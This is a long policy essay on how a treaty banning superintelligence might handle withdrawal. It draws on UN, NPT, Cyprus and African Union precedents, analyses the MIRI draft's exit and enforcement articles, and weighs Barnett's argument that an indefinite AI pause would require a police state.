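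His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people and governments have very varied motives, some of them destructive.

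The second feature matters most for a withdrawal clause. Bostrom imagines a weapon, possibly produced by AI, that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Every state would be better off if none used it, but each has a strong incentive to do so. Better domestic policing wouldn't help, because the governments themselves are the danger. Bostrom concludes that safety would require a global capacity to secure cooperation even where states have strong incentives to defect or "refuse to sign on in the first place". For a technology of this kind, states could then neither lawfully withdraw from a ban nor avoid it by never joining.

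He says the global institution might keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter states from breaking out. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also do. If any malicious person could use a germ to kill billions, he would regard a state that refused mass surveillance to protect its citizens' privacy as comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

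Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because negotiations can take decades and the warning might be short. He notes that during the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real risk and still achieved only limited disarmament. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects governments to agree in a crisis, but it doesn't show that they would build a strong authority any sooner without a crisis.

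Bostrom also concedes serious risks. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology or special interest could end political progress, because it might never allow an experiment that showed a better way. A world government would also be further from ordinary people than national governments are, and its officials might drift away from the public interest. He warns that even an unused surveillance system would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, since later rulers could switch it on. He answers that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one built in panic.

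He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question. He says the hypothesis supports stronger global governance in rough proportion to its probability, but that it is only one reason, and he leaves undecided whether that reason outweighs the dangers.

Bostrom offers no figures for this trade-off, but invented ones can illustrate it. The earlier estimate, which treated six capable states like average treaty members, gave a 26 per cent chance that at least one would leave a ban with an open exit. If half of such departures ended in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 13 per cent. If forbidding withdrawal prevented two in three of these catastrophes, the risk would fall to about 4 per cent, a reduction of nearly 9 percentage points. If stable totalitarianism were exactly as bad as the catastrophe, forbidding withdrawal would then be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of totalitarianism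 by less than that.

Lower participation would cancel the same gain if the prohibition made a capable state about 17 percentage points more likely to stay outside the ban, and states outside also caused catastrophe half the time. All of this assumes that the prohibition stops states from leaving.

### What treaties without an exit clause achieve

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Its drafters left one out in 1945, after Japan, Germany and Italy had all left the League of Nations under a clause that allowed exit on two years' notice. But the drafters didn't forbid withdrawal. They recorded an understanding that the UN would not compel a member to stay if it felt that exceptional circumstances forced it to leave.

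Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 because Malaysia, with which it was in armed conflict, had taken a seat on the Security Council. Helfer counts it among the states that left without a right to do so, but nobody tried to force it back. After President Sukarno lost power, Indonesia announced in September 1966 that it would resume cooperation. The UN treated it as a member that had been away, so it didn't have to apply again and risk a veto. The lack of a withdrawal clause in the UN Charter probably made that return easier.

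The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, has no withdrawal clause either. North Korea joined it in 1981 and announced in August 1997 that it was leaving, after a UN human rights body criticized its record. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless all the other parties agreed.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, went further that autumn, concluding in its General Comment 26 that international law does not let a party withdraw from the Covenant at all. The Committee gave three reasons. First, the drafters had put an exit clause in the optional protocol that allows individual complaints, so the absence of one from the Covenant could hardly be an oversight. Second, a code of basic rights is not the kind of temporary arrangement that implies a right to leave. Third,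 the rights belong to the people living in a country, and once people have that protection, they keep it even if the government changes or the state breaks up.

Lawyers could adapt that last argument to an AI ban by saying that protection from superintelligence belongs to people everywhere, including those in the country that wants to leave, and that no government can give it up for them. The analogy is imperfect because a state that has given up advanced AI might become weaker when a neighbour leaves the ban, whereas a state that respects its citizens' rights doesn't become weaker when a neighbour stops doing so.

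North Korea did resume its dealings with the Committee. It sent in a report in 2000, and its officials answered questions in Geneva the following year. The Committee's ruling had brought them there and kept North Korea's legal duty in force, but the prison camps stayed open, and in 2014 a UN inquiry found that the government was committing crimes against humanity.

States sometimes dispute that they are forbidden to withdraw. In 1971 Senegal gave notice that it was leaving two of the 1958 conventions on the law of the sea, neither of which had an exit clause. Britain replied that Senegal was still bound, and the matter went no further. A similar stalemate over an AI ban would leave the withdrawing state free to keep building AI.

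### Consenting in advance to force

If a written prohibition isn't enough to keep states from leaving, drafters could ask each member to agree in advance that the others may use force against it if it tries. UN members have already accepted something like this. Under the Charter they must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and the Council may authorize military action. But the veto exempts the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A ban that could be enforced against them too would need their separate consent, the kind Baruch asked for and Gromyko refused.

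The Treaty of Guarantee, which Cyprus signed in 1960 with Britain, Greece and Turkey, shows how such consent can go wrong. Cyprus promised to stay independent and to uphold its constitution. Under Article IV, if joint action proved impossible, each guarantor reserved the right to act alone, "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty had created. The treaty had no exit clause. By 1964 President Makarios wanted to end it, and his government argued at the UN that the treaty could not entitle anyone to use military force.

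Ten years later the military rulers of Greece backed a coup against Makarios, and Turkey landed troops on 20 July 1974, citing Article IV. The coup collapsed within days. In August Turkey attacked again and took more than a third of the island, and Turkish troops are still there 52 years later. Even if the first landing was legal, it's hard to see how a lasting partition served the only aim Article IV allowed. No court or committee had to approve the action first, and none could order Turkey to leave once it had achieved its stated aim.

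African governments later wrote a more careful version. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The assembly of heads of state must decide first, so no neighbour can act alone. A member can also end its consent to intervention by leaving the Union on a year's notice.

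The Union came closest to using this power in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorized a force of 5,000 and said it would recommend action under Article 4(h) if Burundi's government refused to admit the force. President Pierre Nkurunziza threatened to fight the troops as invaders. In January 2016 the Union's heads of state decided not to send them without his agreement. Burundi had consented to such interventions fifteen years earlier, but the other members weren't prepared to act on that consent when its government objected.

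A government may invite foreign troops in, as Mali invited France in 2013, but it is disputed whether an earlier government's consent still makes an intervention lawful once the present government has withdrawn it. One view is that a treaty binds later governments, so a state cannot revoke this promise on its own any more than it could revoke another treaty promise. The opposing view relies on Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on developing international law, counts the ban on aggression among those rules, so a treaty that licensed an invasion over the present government's objection might be void.

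Lawyers have not settled whether a state can revoke its advance consent to the use of force against it. If it can do so at any time, the clause fails just when the ban authority needs it. If it can't, people may face an attack because of consent their government gave before they were born. Drafters could reduce the difficulty by limiting consent to disabling particular data centres after an independent finding and setting a date by which any foreign personnel must leave, but they would still need somebody willing to carry out the operation.

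### Which states pressure can hold without force

Governments have given up things they badly wanted under much milder pressure than force or the threat of it, mostly when they needed something from the country applying the pressure. This is evidence against the dilemma's third premise, that nothing less than force or the threat of it can keep a determined state in a ban it has no lawful way to leave.

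In the mid-1970s South Korea was buying a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. The United States, which defended South Korea and helped finance its nuclear power industry, made clear that it might withdraw both kinds of support. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976 and still has no nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which was just as dependent on the United States, made a similar commitment that year, but by 1987 it was building a plutonium facility again. It stopped in 1988, after a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. American pressure worked on Taiwan both times, but the first success lasted only about ten years, and the second depended on the official's information.

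Losing a benefit can put pressure on a state even faster. The EU treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro while remaining in the EU. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms by 61 per cent to 39. By then the European Central Bank had capped its emergency lending, and Greece's banks were closed. Eight days after the vote, without any threat of force, the government accepted terms at least as harsh, and Greece is still in the euro. But Greece needed the central bank's money within days, and few countries would suffer so quickly from losing the benefits of an AI ban.

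Denying supplies seems more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries tightened their controls. India didn't test again until 1998. Political caution in Delhi explains part of that 24-year gap, and India kept preparing during it. For an AI ban, a delay of that length would be a great success. A chip embargo might cause a much shorter delay if the country had already stockpiled chips or could make its own.

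Sanctions also last only as long as the governments imposing them are willing to maintain them. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment programme. By 1981 it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it waived the sanctions and offered a large aid package. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons. A state that left an AI ban might likewise wait for a crisis in which the others needed its help.

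The third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about states in general. It fits a government with its own chips, few vital imports and leaders who can ignore public hardship, and a great power is most likely to meet that description. Most other governments depend on others for chips, credit or military protection, and could probably be kept in the ban for years without using military force.

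Forbidding withdrawal would also make milder pressure easier to justify legally. When a state breaks a treaty, the law of state responsibility allows the states it has injured to suspend some of their own obligations towards it, as long as they don't use force. They might freeze its foreign reserves or withdraw trade concessions that another agreement guarantees. If the state had left lawfully, they would need another legal ground for the same measures.

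## Letting a state leave only without its AI chips

A treaty could also let states leave on condition that they first give up the hardware needed to build superintelligence. Supporters hope this would give governments a way out without exposing the remaining members to a new competitor with working data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), known here as the MIRI draft, puts the idea into treaty language. It was written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

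### How a state would leave under Article XV

The agreement would have no end date. Under Article XV, a member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT uses nearly the same wording, and it also lets the state judge its own reasons. A withdrawing member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. The notice would go to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and coordinate inspections. Unlike an NPT notice, it would not have to describe the extraordinary events. This omission is strange, because the other members would very much want to know whether the withdrawing state had discovered a secret project.

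The NPT sets no conditions on what a departing state may keep, but the MIRI draft does. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to help the Technical Body and members of the draft's governing council certify that it could not develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it left. In particular, it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to recipients the council had approved, or make them permanently inoperable. Inspectors would supervise the work.

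A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the agreement, compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A state that left would therefore lose most of the data centres that run ordinary commercial AI. Members could keep using such chips in monitored buildings, so a state would have less AI after leaving than before. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that states that withdraw give up the right to AI infrastructure.

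A state that left would keep its researchers and perhaps its smaller clusters. If it had a thousand clusters of 16 chips, the treaty would no longer require it to keep those 16,000 chips apart. Inspectors might refuse to certify a country as harmless while it held that many, but the draft sets no limit on the total.

A state that has withdrawn could also still face force, because the last paragraph of Article XV keeps it subject to protective actions if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence.

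An earlier version, *Article XV*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. In that version, only an international agency supervised the departing state. The November draft also gives a role to the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If either wanted to leave, its main rival would help decide where its chips went.

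This leaves states only a narrow right to withdraw. A government could use it to get rid of inspectors or protest how the other members ran the agreement. It could hardly use it to respond to a rival's progress towards superintelligence, because it would have to give up its AI chips while facing that rival. The clause therefore offers little of the insurance that Helfer says persuades governments to sign treaties.

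Conditional exit also protects members less against an overbearing authority. As in Buchanan and Faith's model of secession, the authority could demand more of members that would lose more by leaving, and members leaving the ban would lose all their large data centres.

### When Article XII allows force

Article XII lets any member take protective actions, alone and without asking permission, against another member, a non-party or a private group. The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement's main prohibitions. The article sets no test of credibility and does not require anyone else to confirm the evidence first.

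The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force should be a last resort. Members should first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A nearly finished training run would surely qualify, so the exception could cover many of the cases where a government would want to use force.

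If milder measures fail or would take too long, the acting state may use cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seize chip clusters, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware and the facilities that house it. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the operation as a pretext for taking territory, overthrowing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The draft also prohibits permanent occupation and annexation, which the Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee did not expressly prohibit.

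As soon as security permits, the acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. It must also stop if it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

The other members promise not to retaliate against a protective action that meets these terms or treat it as aggression. The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it may order extra monitoring of the offender, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions against the offender. But the council decides by consensus, as MIRI explains, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The earlier version, If Anyone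 Builds It's *Article XII*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the parties, but the November text drops that step.

Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement could leave all this unwritten, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to spell it out because a clear threat deters better and written rules can limit abuse. They add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The rules might restrain a government that would have attacked anyway, but they might also encourage a hesitant one, because the other members would have promised in advance not to punish it.

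### Alternatives to seizing chips by force

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for withdrawal "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record". They also acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. In their commentary, they suggest some stronger barriers that are not in the draft.

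The United States and China could install mutual kill switches in their large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. If one left the ban and refused to cooperate, the other could shut down its clusters without sending troops or bombers. But each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple much of its economy, and a false alarm or a hacker could do the same damage.

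Hardware locks on new chips would be less drastic. Each chip would need regular approval from several states to keep working. If a country left, the others could withhold approval, and its chips would shut down. The country would then have to break the locks or rely on older chips made without them. The locks would take years to become effective because unlocked chips would still be in use when the scheme began.

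Members could also put important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the ban. A host government could switch off the power on its own territory without attacking anyone. However, the host would then have the chips, so drafters would need to find countries with little prospect of using them to build superintelligence.

### Nuclear precedents for conditional exit

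The idea of siting dangerous plants so that nobody gains much by seizing them predates the Baruch Plan. In March 1946 a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, published a report by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. The board proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous nuclear plants and distribute them among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know at once what it intended. For protection, the consultants relied on other countries having similar plants, so that the seizure would not give that government a decisive lead.

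This kind of balance would work better for bombs than for superintelligence. Countries with comparable plants could build bombs too and deter the state that had broken the agreement. But if any developer of superintelligence endangers everyone, distributing data centres evenly would only let all the competitors start racing at the same time. The MIRI draft is therefore designed to remove a departing state's chips rather than ensure that other states have comparable ones.

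The 1946 report also shows how a technical mistake can undermine a rule about what states may safely keep. It described "denatured" nuclear fuel as so hard to turn into bombs that governments could use it in their own reactors. Within weeks, the US government had to publish a more cautious statement by a group of scientists. The MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold could similarly go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today.

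After North Korea left the NPT, several experts and governments proposed conditions on withdrawal. The most relevant proposal came from Pierre Goldschmidt, who had headed the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency until 2005. The standard inspection agreement for non-nuclear members lasts only as long as they belong to the NPT, so a state that leaves can end inspections. Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, covering any state that withdrew after the Agency had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The resolution would treat such a withdrawal as a threat to international peace and require the state to let the Agency supervise the removal of materials and equipment it had obtained under safeguards as an NPT member.

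Goldschmidt's is the closest earlier proposal to Article XV, but it would apply only to proven violators. The MIRI draft would take large chip clusters from every state that withdraws, including one that had always complied. This broader rule is easier to justify if a withdrawing state could build superintelligence before anyone could establish a violation, though a compliant government would be harder to convince.

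In September 2009, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which did not go as far as Goldschmidt wanted. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, but it did not decide in advance how it would respond. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged, but did not require, countries that export nuclear technology to make buyers agree that the supplier could demand its material and equipment back if the buyer left the NPT.

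NPT members have never agreed to tighten Article X, and Scher and colleagues observe that they have never amended the treaty at all. Several Western governments proposed conditions on withdrawal, but some developing countries replied that these would rewrite a right they had accepted as part of the original bargain. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences failed to agree on a final document because of other disputes.

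For an AI ban, a right of return could be more practical than a general duty to disarm. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC's most important machines. Those companies could lease their products or sell them with a return clause, which would give the supplier's government a contractual claim as well as a treaty claim. The clause would not cover chips that a country made itself, and a buyer could keep its chips by refusing to return them.

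### Exit terms in other AI proposals

Other plans for limiting AI have much looser exit terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would forbid AI systems that took more than a set amount of computation to build. Its exit clause closely follows the NPT's but requires six months' notice. A departing member would not have to give up anything. On the day its obligations ended, it could start a training run above the cap in data centres it had built as a member.

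Miotti and three co-authors published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It calls for measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and then for international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between governments. Its outline of these phases includes a goal of stability but no rule on withdrawal.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of powerful models and make members pause any model that government safety institutes judged too dangerous. The recommended provisions do not mention withdrawal. If negotiators adopted them unchanged, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, and members would have no clear right to leave.

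*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training computation. The limit would last five years while a new organization worked out when the parties could safely relax it. If extraordinary events occurred, a party could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose that period by imagining a non-party that buys enough chips to catch up with the parties and starts building a data centre. The parties would need time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months.

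| Proposal | May a member leave? | Notice | Must it give up its chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's compute-cap treaty (2023) | Yes, for extraordinary events | 6 months | No |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | No rule in the outline | None given | None given |
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty (2025) | No provision | None given | None given |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Yes, for extraordinary events | 12 months | Yes |
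| Finke's recommendation (2026) | Yes, if a capable state is outside | 4 months | No |

None of the proposals that set exit terms bars withdrawal outright. Finke comes closest, recommending that negotiators leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. One reason he gives is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers from 1922. No member could leave before the end of 1936. From then on, any member could end the treaty for all five, provided it had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later, the earliest date its terms allowed. The lack of an early exit may have helped to keep Japan in the treaty for a time, but it did not change Japan's aims.

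Finke and the drafters at MIRI disagree about what withdrawal is for. Finke wants members to be free to outpace a non-party that is catching up. The MIRI draft would require members to stop that non-party and would bar them from building superintelligence first. Finke's approach makes sense if the main danger is that a less careful country will take the lead. But if superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it, his clause would restart the race to build it just when the ban was most needed.

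### When a leaver keeps its chips

MIRI presents orderly withdrawal as one way the agreement could avert military conflict. That could work if the departing government handed over its chips, since the other governments would have little left to fear. A government that gives notice, stops cooperating and keeps its chips is a harder case.

The draft does not say clearly whether such a state would still leave after 12 months. Article XV states the right to withdraw in one paragraph and the duty to cooperate in the next, without making the right depend on the duty. A government could therefore stall for a year and then announce that it had left. The other states would reply that it had broken its duties while still bound by them.

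Drafters could close this gap by letting a withdrawal take effect only once inspectors certify that the chips are gone. The landmine treaty similarly delays withdrawal by a state at war until the war ends. But whoever controlled the certificate could then block the withdrawal. Inspectors could ask to search one more warehouse every few months, and a state that had surrendered all its chips might never be able to prove it.

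It is also uncertain whether other members could attack a state just for keeping its chips. Article XII requires evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence, but a government might want the chips for its banks and hospitals, or as a precaution in case a rival had hidden some. Under Article XI, which deals with disputes, the council could order the state to give up its chips and recommend protective actions if it refused. Somebody would then have to take or destroy the chips by force, or frighten the government into giving them up.

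The dilemma's third premise therefore still applies to conditional exit. The confrontation would come during the notice period, rather than after a state had lawfully left, as it would with an open exit. The earlier timing helps because inspectors would still be in the country and would know where most of the chips were, and the state would be breaking a promise that still bound it. As the draft is written, a government could promise to do everything in the twelfth month. If the draft instead required a leaver to surrender a twelfth of its registered chips every month, the other states would know within weeks whether it meant to comply.

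Syria's surrender of its chemical weapons offers some evidence about how a forced surrender of AI chips might go. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Under that threat, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn, and by June 2014, despite a civil war, foreign ships had taken away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria did not give up everything, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Removing most of a chemical arsenal still greatly reduces the number of people it can kill, whereas a hidden remnant of an AI chip stock might be enough to defeat a ban.

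Some invented numbers show how much would depend on the threat of force. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that staying in the ban is worth 15 to a government. Controlling superintelligence is worth 20 to it, and keeping its chips only to have the others destroy them is worth −30. If the others would attack with probability p, refusing to disarm is worth 20(1 − p) − 30p, or 20 − 50p. That is more than 15 only if p is below 10 per cent, so even a doubtful threat would keep this government in the ban. A government that valued superintelligence at 60 would refuse to disarm unless the probability was at least 50 per cent. Neither government would leave without its chips, since it could do better by staying.

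The remaining members could probably make a convincing threat against a medium-sized country with a few large data centres, but hardly against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would be the ban's main enforcers. These two countries are also the best placed to build superintelligence after leaving.

Countries that supply the chip industry would have a different kind of leverage. If the Netherlands left, the remaining members would have to take over or dismantle equipment that every advanced chip factory needs. They might offer the Netherlands concessions instead, which would encourage other supplier countries to threaten to leave.

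### Self-defence against states outside the ban

The MIRI draft allows members to attack states that never joined the agreement as well as states that have left it. Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. They argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before anyone has built it. However, in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces the earlier version, the drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law".

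Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, even if the system might later escape and kill people. If it did escape, the government that built it would have caused a disaster without attacking anyone.

Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite a standard that US secretary of state Daniel Webster set after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General took a similar view of imminent attacks. It advised states facing a more distant threat to take their evidence to the Security Council. A data centre that might produce superintelligence in eight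 months looks much more like a distant threat than an imminent one.

The Security Council has considered a fairly close parallel. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, and said it had acted in self-defence because the reactor would have produced material for bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments have reacted less firmly to some later strikes. Hardly any protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, though their silence is weak evidence that they thought the strike lawful.

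Scher and colleagues' precedents for protective actions include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that doing so is legal. Iran and Iraq were also members of the NPT, so their attackers could at least accuse them of breaking its rules. For action against a state that has left a treaty, Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, under which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006. That precedent supports collective sanctions, but it does not show that one country may bomb another on its own judgment.

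A state that never joined the ban would have a stronger defence than Iran or Iraq. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a country's armaments only through rules the country has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. By that reasoning, a non-party that built a large data centre would break no rule unless the ban had become part of customary law. Without a breach, other states could not justify a strike, or even sabotage, as a response to one.

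The drafters' best legal argument starts from the purpose of self-defence. Webster's standard assumes that a state can watch an army gather and still have time to respond. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance to act would come during its training. When deciding whether a threat is imminent, some government lawyers, mainly in Britain and the United States, already consider whether a state will have another chance to defend itself. Supporters could also cite the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

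The last-chance argument depends on facts that governments dispute. A state would have to believe that the system was close to completion, that it would be uncontrollable or hostile, and that only force would stop it. A rival with a commercial or military motive could claim to believe all this about almost any large training run. The Osirak decision also counts against the argument, because Israel had said it needed to strike before the reactor started operating.

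A promise among members not to treat protective actions as aggression would not bind a non-party, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not accepted it. Obligations under the UN Charter also prevail over those in any other treaty, under Article 103. A non-party whose data centres were attacked could therefore claim the right of self-defence, and its allies could lawfully come to its aid.

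A former member would be in a weaker position than a state that never joined, because it would have agreed that Article XII would continue to apply after it left, and treaties may contain clauses that outlast withdrawal. But this agreement would be a form of advance consent to force, and lawyers disagree about whether a later government could revoke that consent.

The Security Council offers a safer legal route. It can find a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack, and it can authorize force against any country, including one that hasn't joined the ban. If the United States and China both wanted a third country stopped, they might persuade the other permanent members to agree. This route would not work against the five permanent members, because each could veto the resolution.

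If the Security Council did not approve, members might have to act without it, as NATO did when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. An independent commission later called that campaign illegal but legitimate. China, which would be one of the two leading enforcers under the MIRI draft, had voted for a Security Council resolution demanding that the bombing stop.

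## Rejecting the choice: no ban, or deterrence without a treaty

Open exit, no exit and conditional exit are all rules for a ban that governments have decided to adopt. Some critics oppose any lasting ban because they think policing it would do more harm than letting a few states escape it. Others expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, with no treaty to join or leave.

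### Barnett's argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, examines legal limits that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Barnett defines advanced AI as AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the pause would forbid more than a ban on superintelligence alone.

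Barnett argues that a country that broke the pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares it to a tax haven. Governments have repeatedly tried to close tax havens, but the havens survive because each one profits from undercutting the others. If the world can't stop that, it can hardly keep countries from pursuing much larger gains unless it has something close to a world government. Creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

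The comparison understates how much pressure a frightened neighbour can apply. In 1962 France put customs barriers around Monaco, and the next year Monaco agreed to let France tax French citizens living there. Governments that thought superintelligence might kill their own people would presumably press a state that defected much harder, and they wouldn't need a world government to do so.

Barnett's case for a police state rests on the falling cost of AI. He reckons, from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He calculates that if an international ban raised that price by 1,000 per cent, continued hardware progress might undo the increase within a decade.

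Better software would offset an elevenfold rise in price sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months. If both trends continued, the increase would lose its effect in about two years. A ban would therefore also have to stop research on better methods, much of which comes from small teams who publish their ideas online. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, including limits on what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

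He admits that this is uncertain, and he doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting it. He says readers can take the argument either as a reason to think a lasting pause is impossible or as a measure of the harm in attempting one.

An end date in the treaty might not keep the ban temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove a new system safe. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, so ending the pause could produce a sudden jump in capability that governments would be afraid to allow. If states were free to withdraw, a state that did so could make the same jump.

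Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, also opposed a pause in 2023. She doubts that governments could ever agree on a global pause, and argues that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She leaves the details of that danger to Barnett and focuses on partial pauses, which she expects to push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

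### Policing chips instead of people

One reader who replied to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* was puzzled that it linked a pause to a police state. If AI had hardly changed by 2230, the reader would guess that the reasons were strong norms, hardware controls and better ways of telling dangerous computing from harmless computing. The reader also questioned Barnett's price calculation, arguing that chips improve quickly because they are so profitable, and that a ban that made them ten times as expensive would discourage companies from developing better ones.

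Hardware is convenient to monitor. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could find undeclared data centres in satellite images, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. As long as a developer needs thousands of chips, an authority can watch factories and warehouses and leave private homes alone.

This answers Barnett better for the early years of a ban than for the later ones. If software kept improving, the authority would have to track smaller and smaller machines owned by more and more people, or admit it could no longer enforce the ban. Hardware controls might still delay superintelligence by several decades, which could be enough if researchers used the time to learn how to build it safely.

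Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could make later inspections less intrusive, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. They think it might help when AI development needs less computing power. The inspector could examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden system, so human officials would never see the owner's secrets. But someone would still choose what the inspector looked for, and a later government could tell it to look for dissidents.

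### Whether governments would drop the ban first

Another reader told Barnett that people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. In that case, campaigning for a pause would add very little to the risk of tyranny, even if Barnett is right about what an indefinite pause would require.

Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments ruled some of the most powerful states of the last century. These facts show that tyranny is a realistic concern, but they are weaker evidence about a worldwide tyranny, because a closed autocracy need not be totalitarian and none of these regimes ruled the world.

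Some invented numbers illustrate where the two disagree. Suppose a ban has a 40 per cent chance of lasting until ordinary computers are powerful enough to build superintelligence. The chance of mass surveillance would then be 10 per cent if governments chose it over ending the ban in one case out of four, but below 1 per cent if they chose it in one case out of fifty. Barnett's argument about what enforcement requires doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

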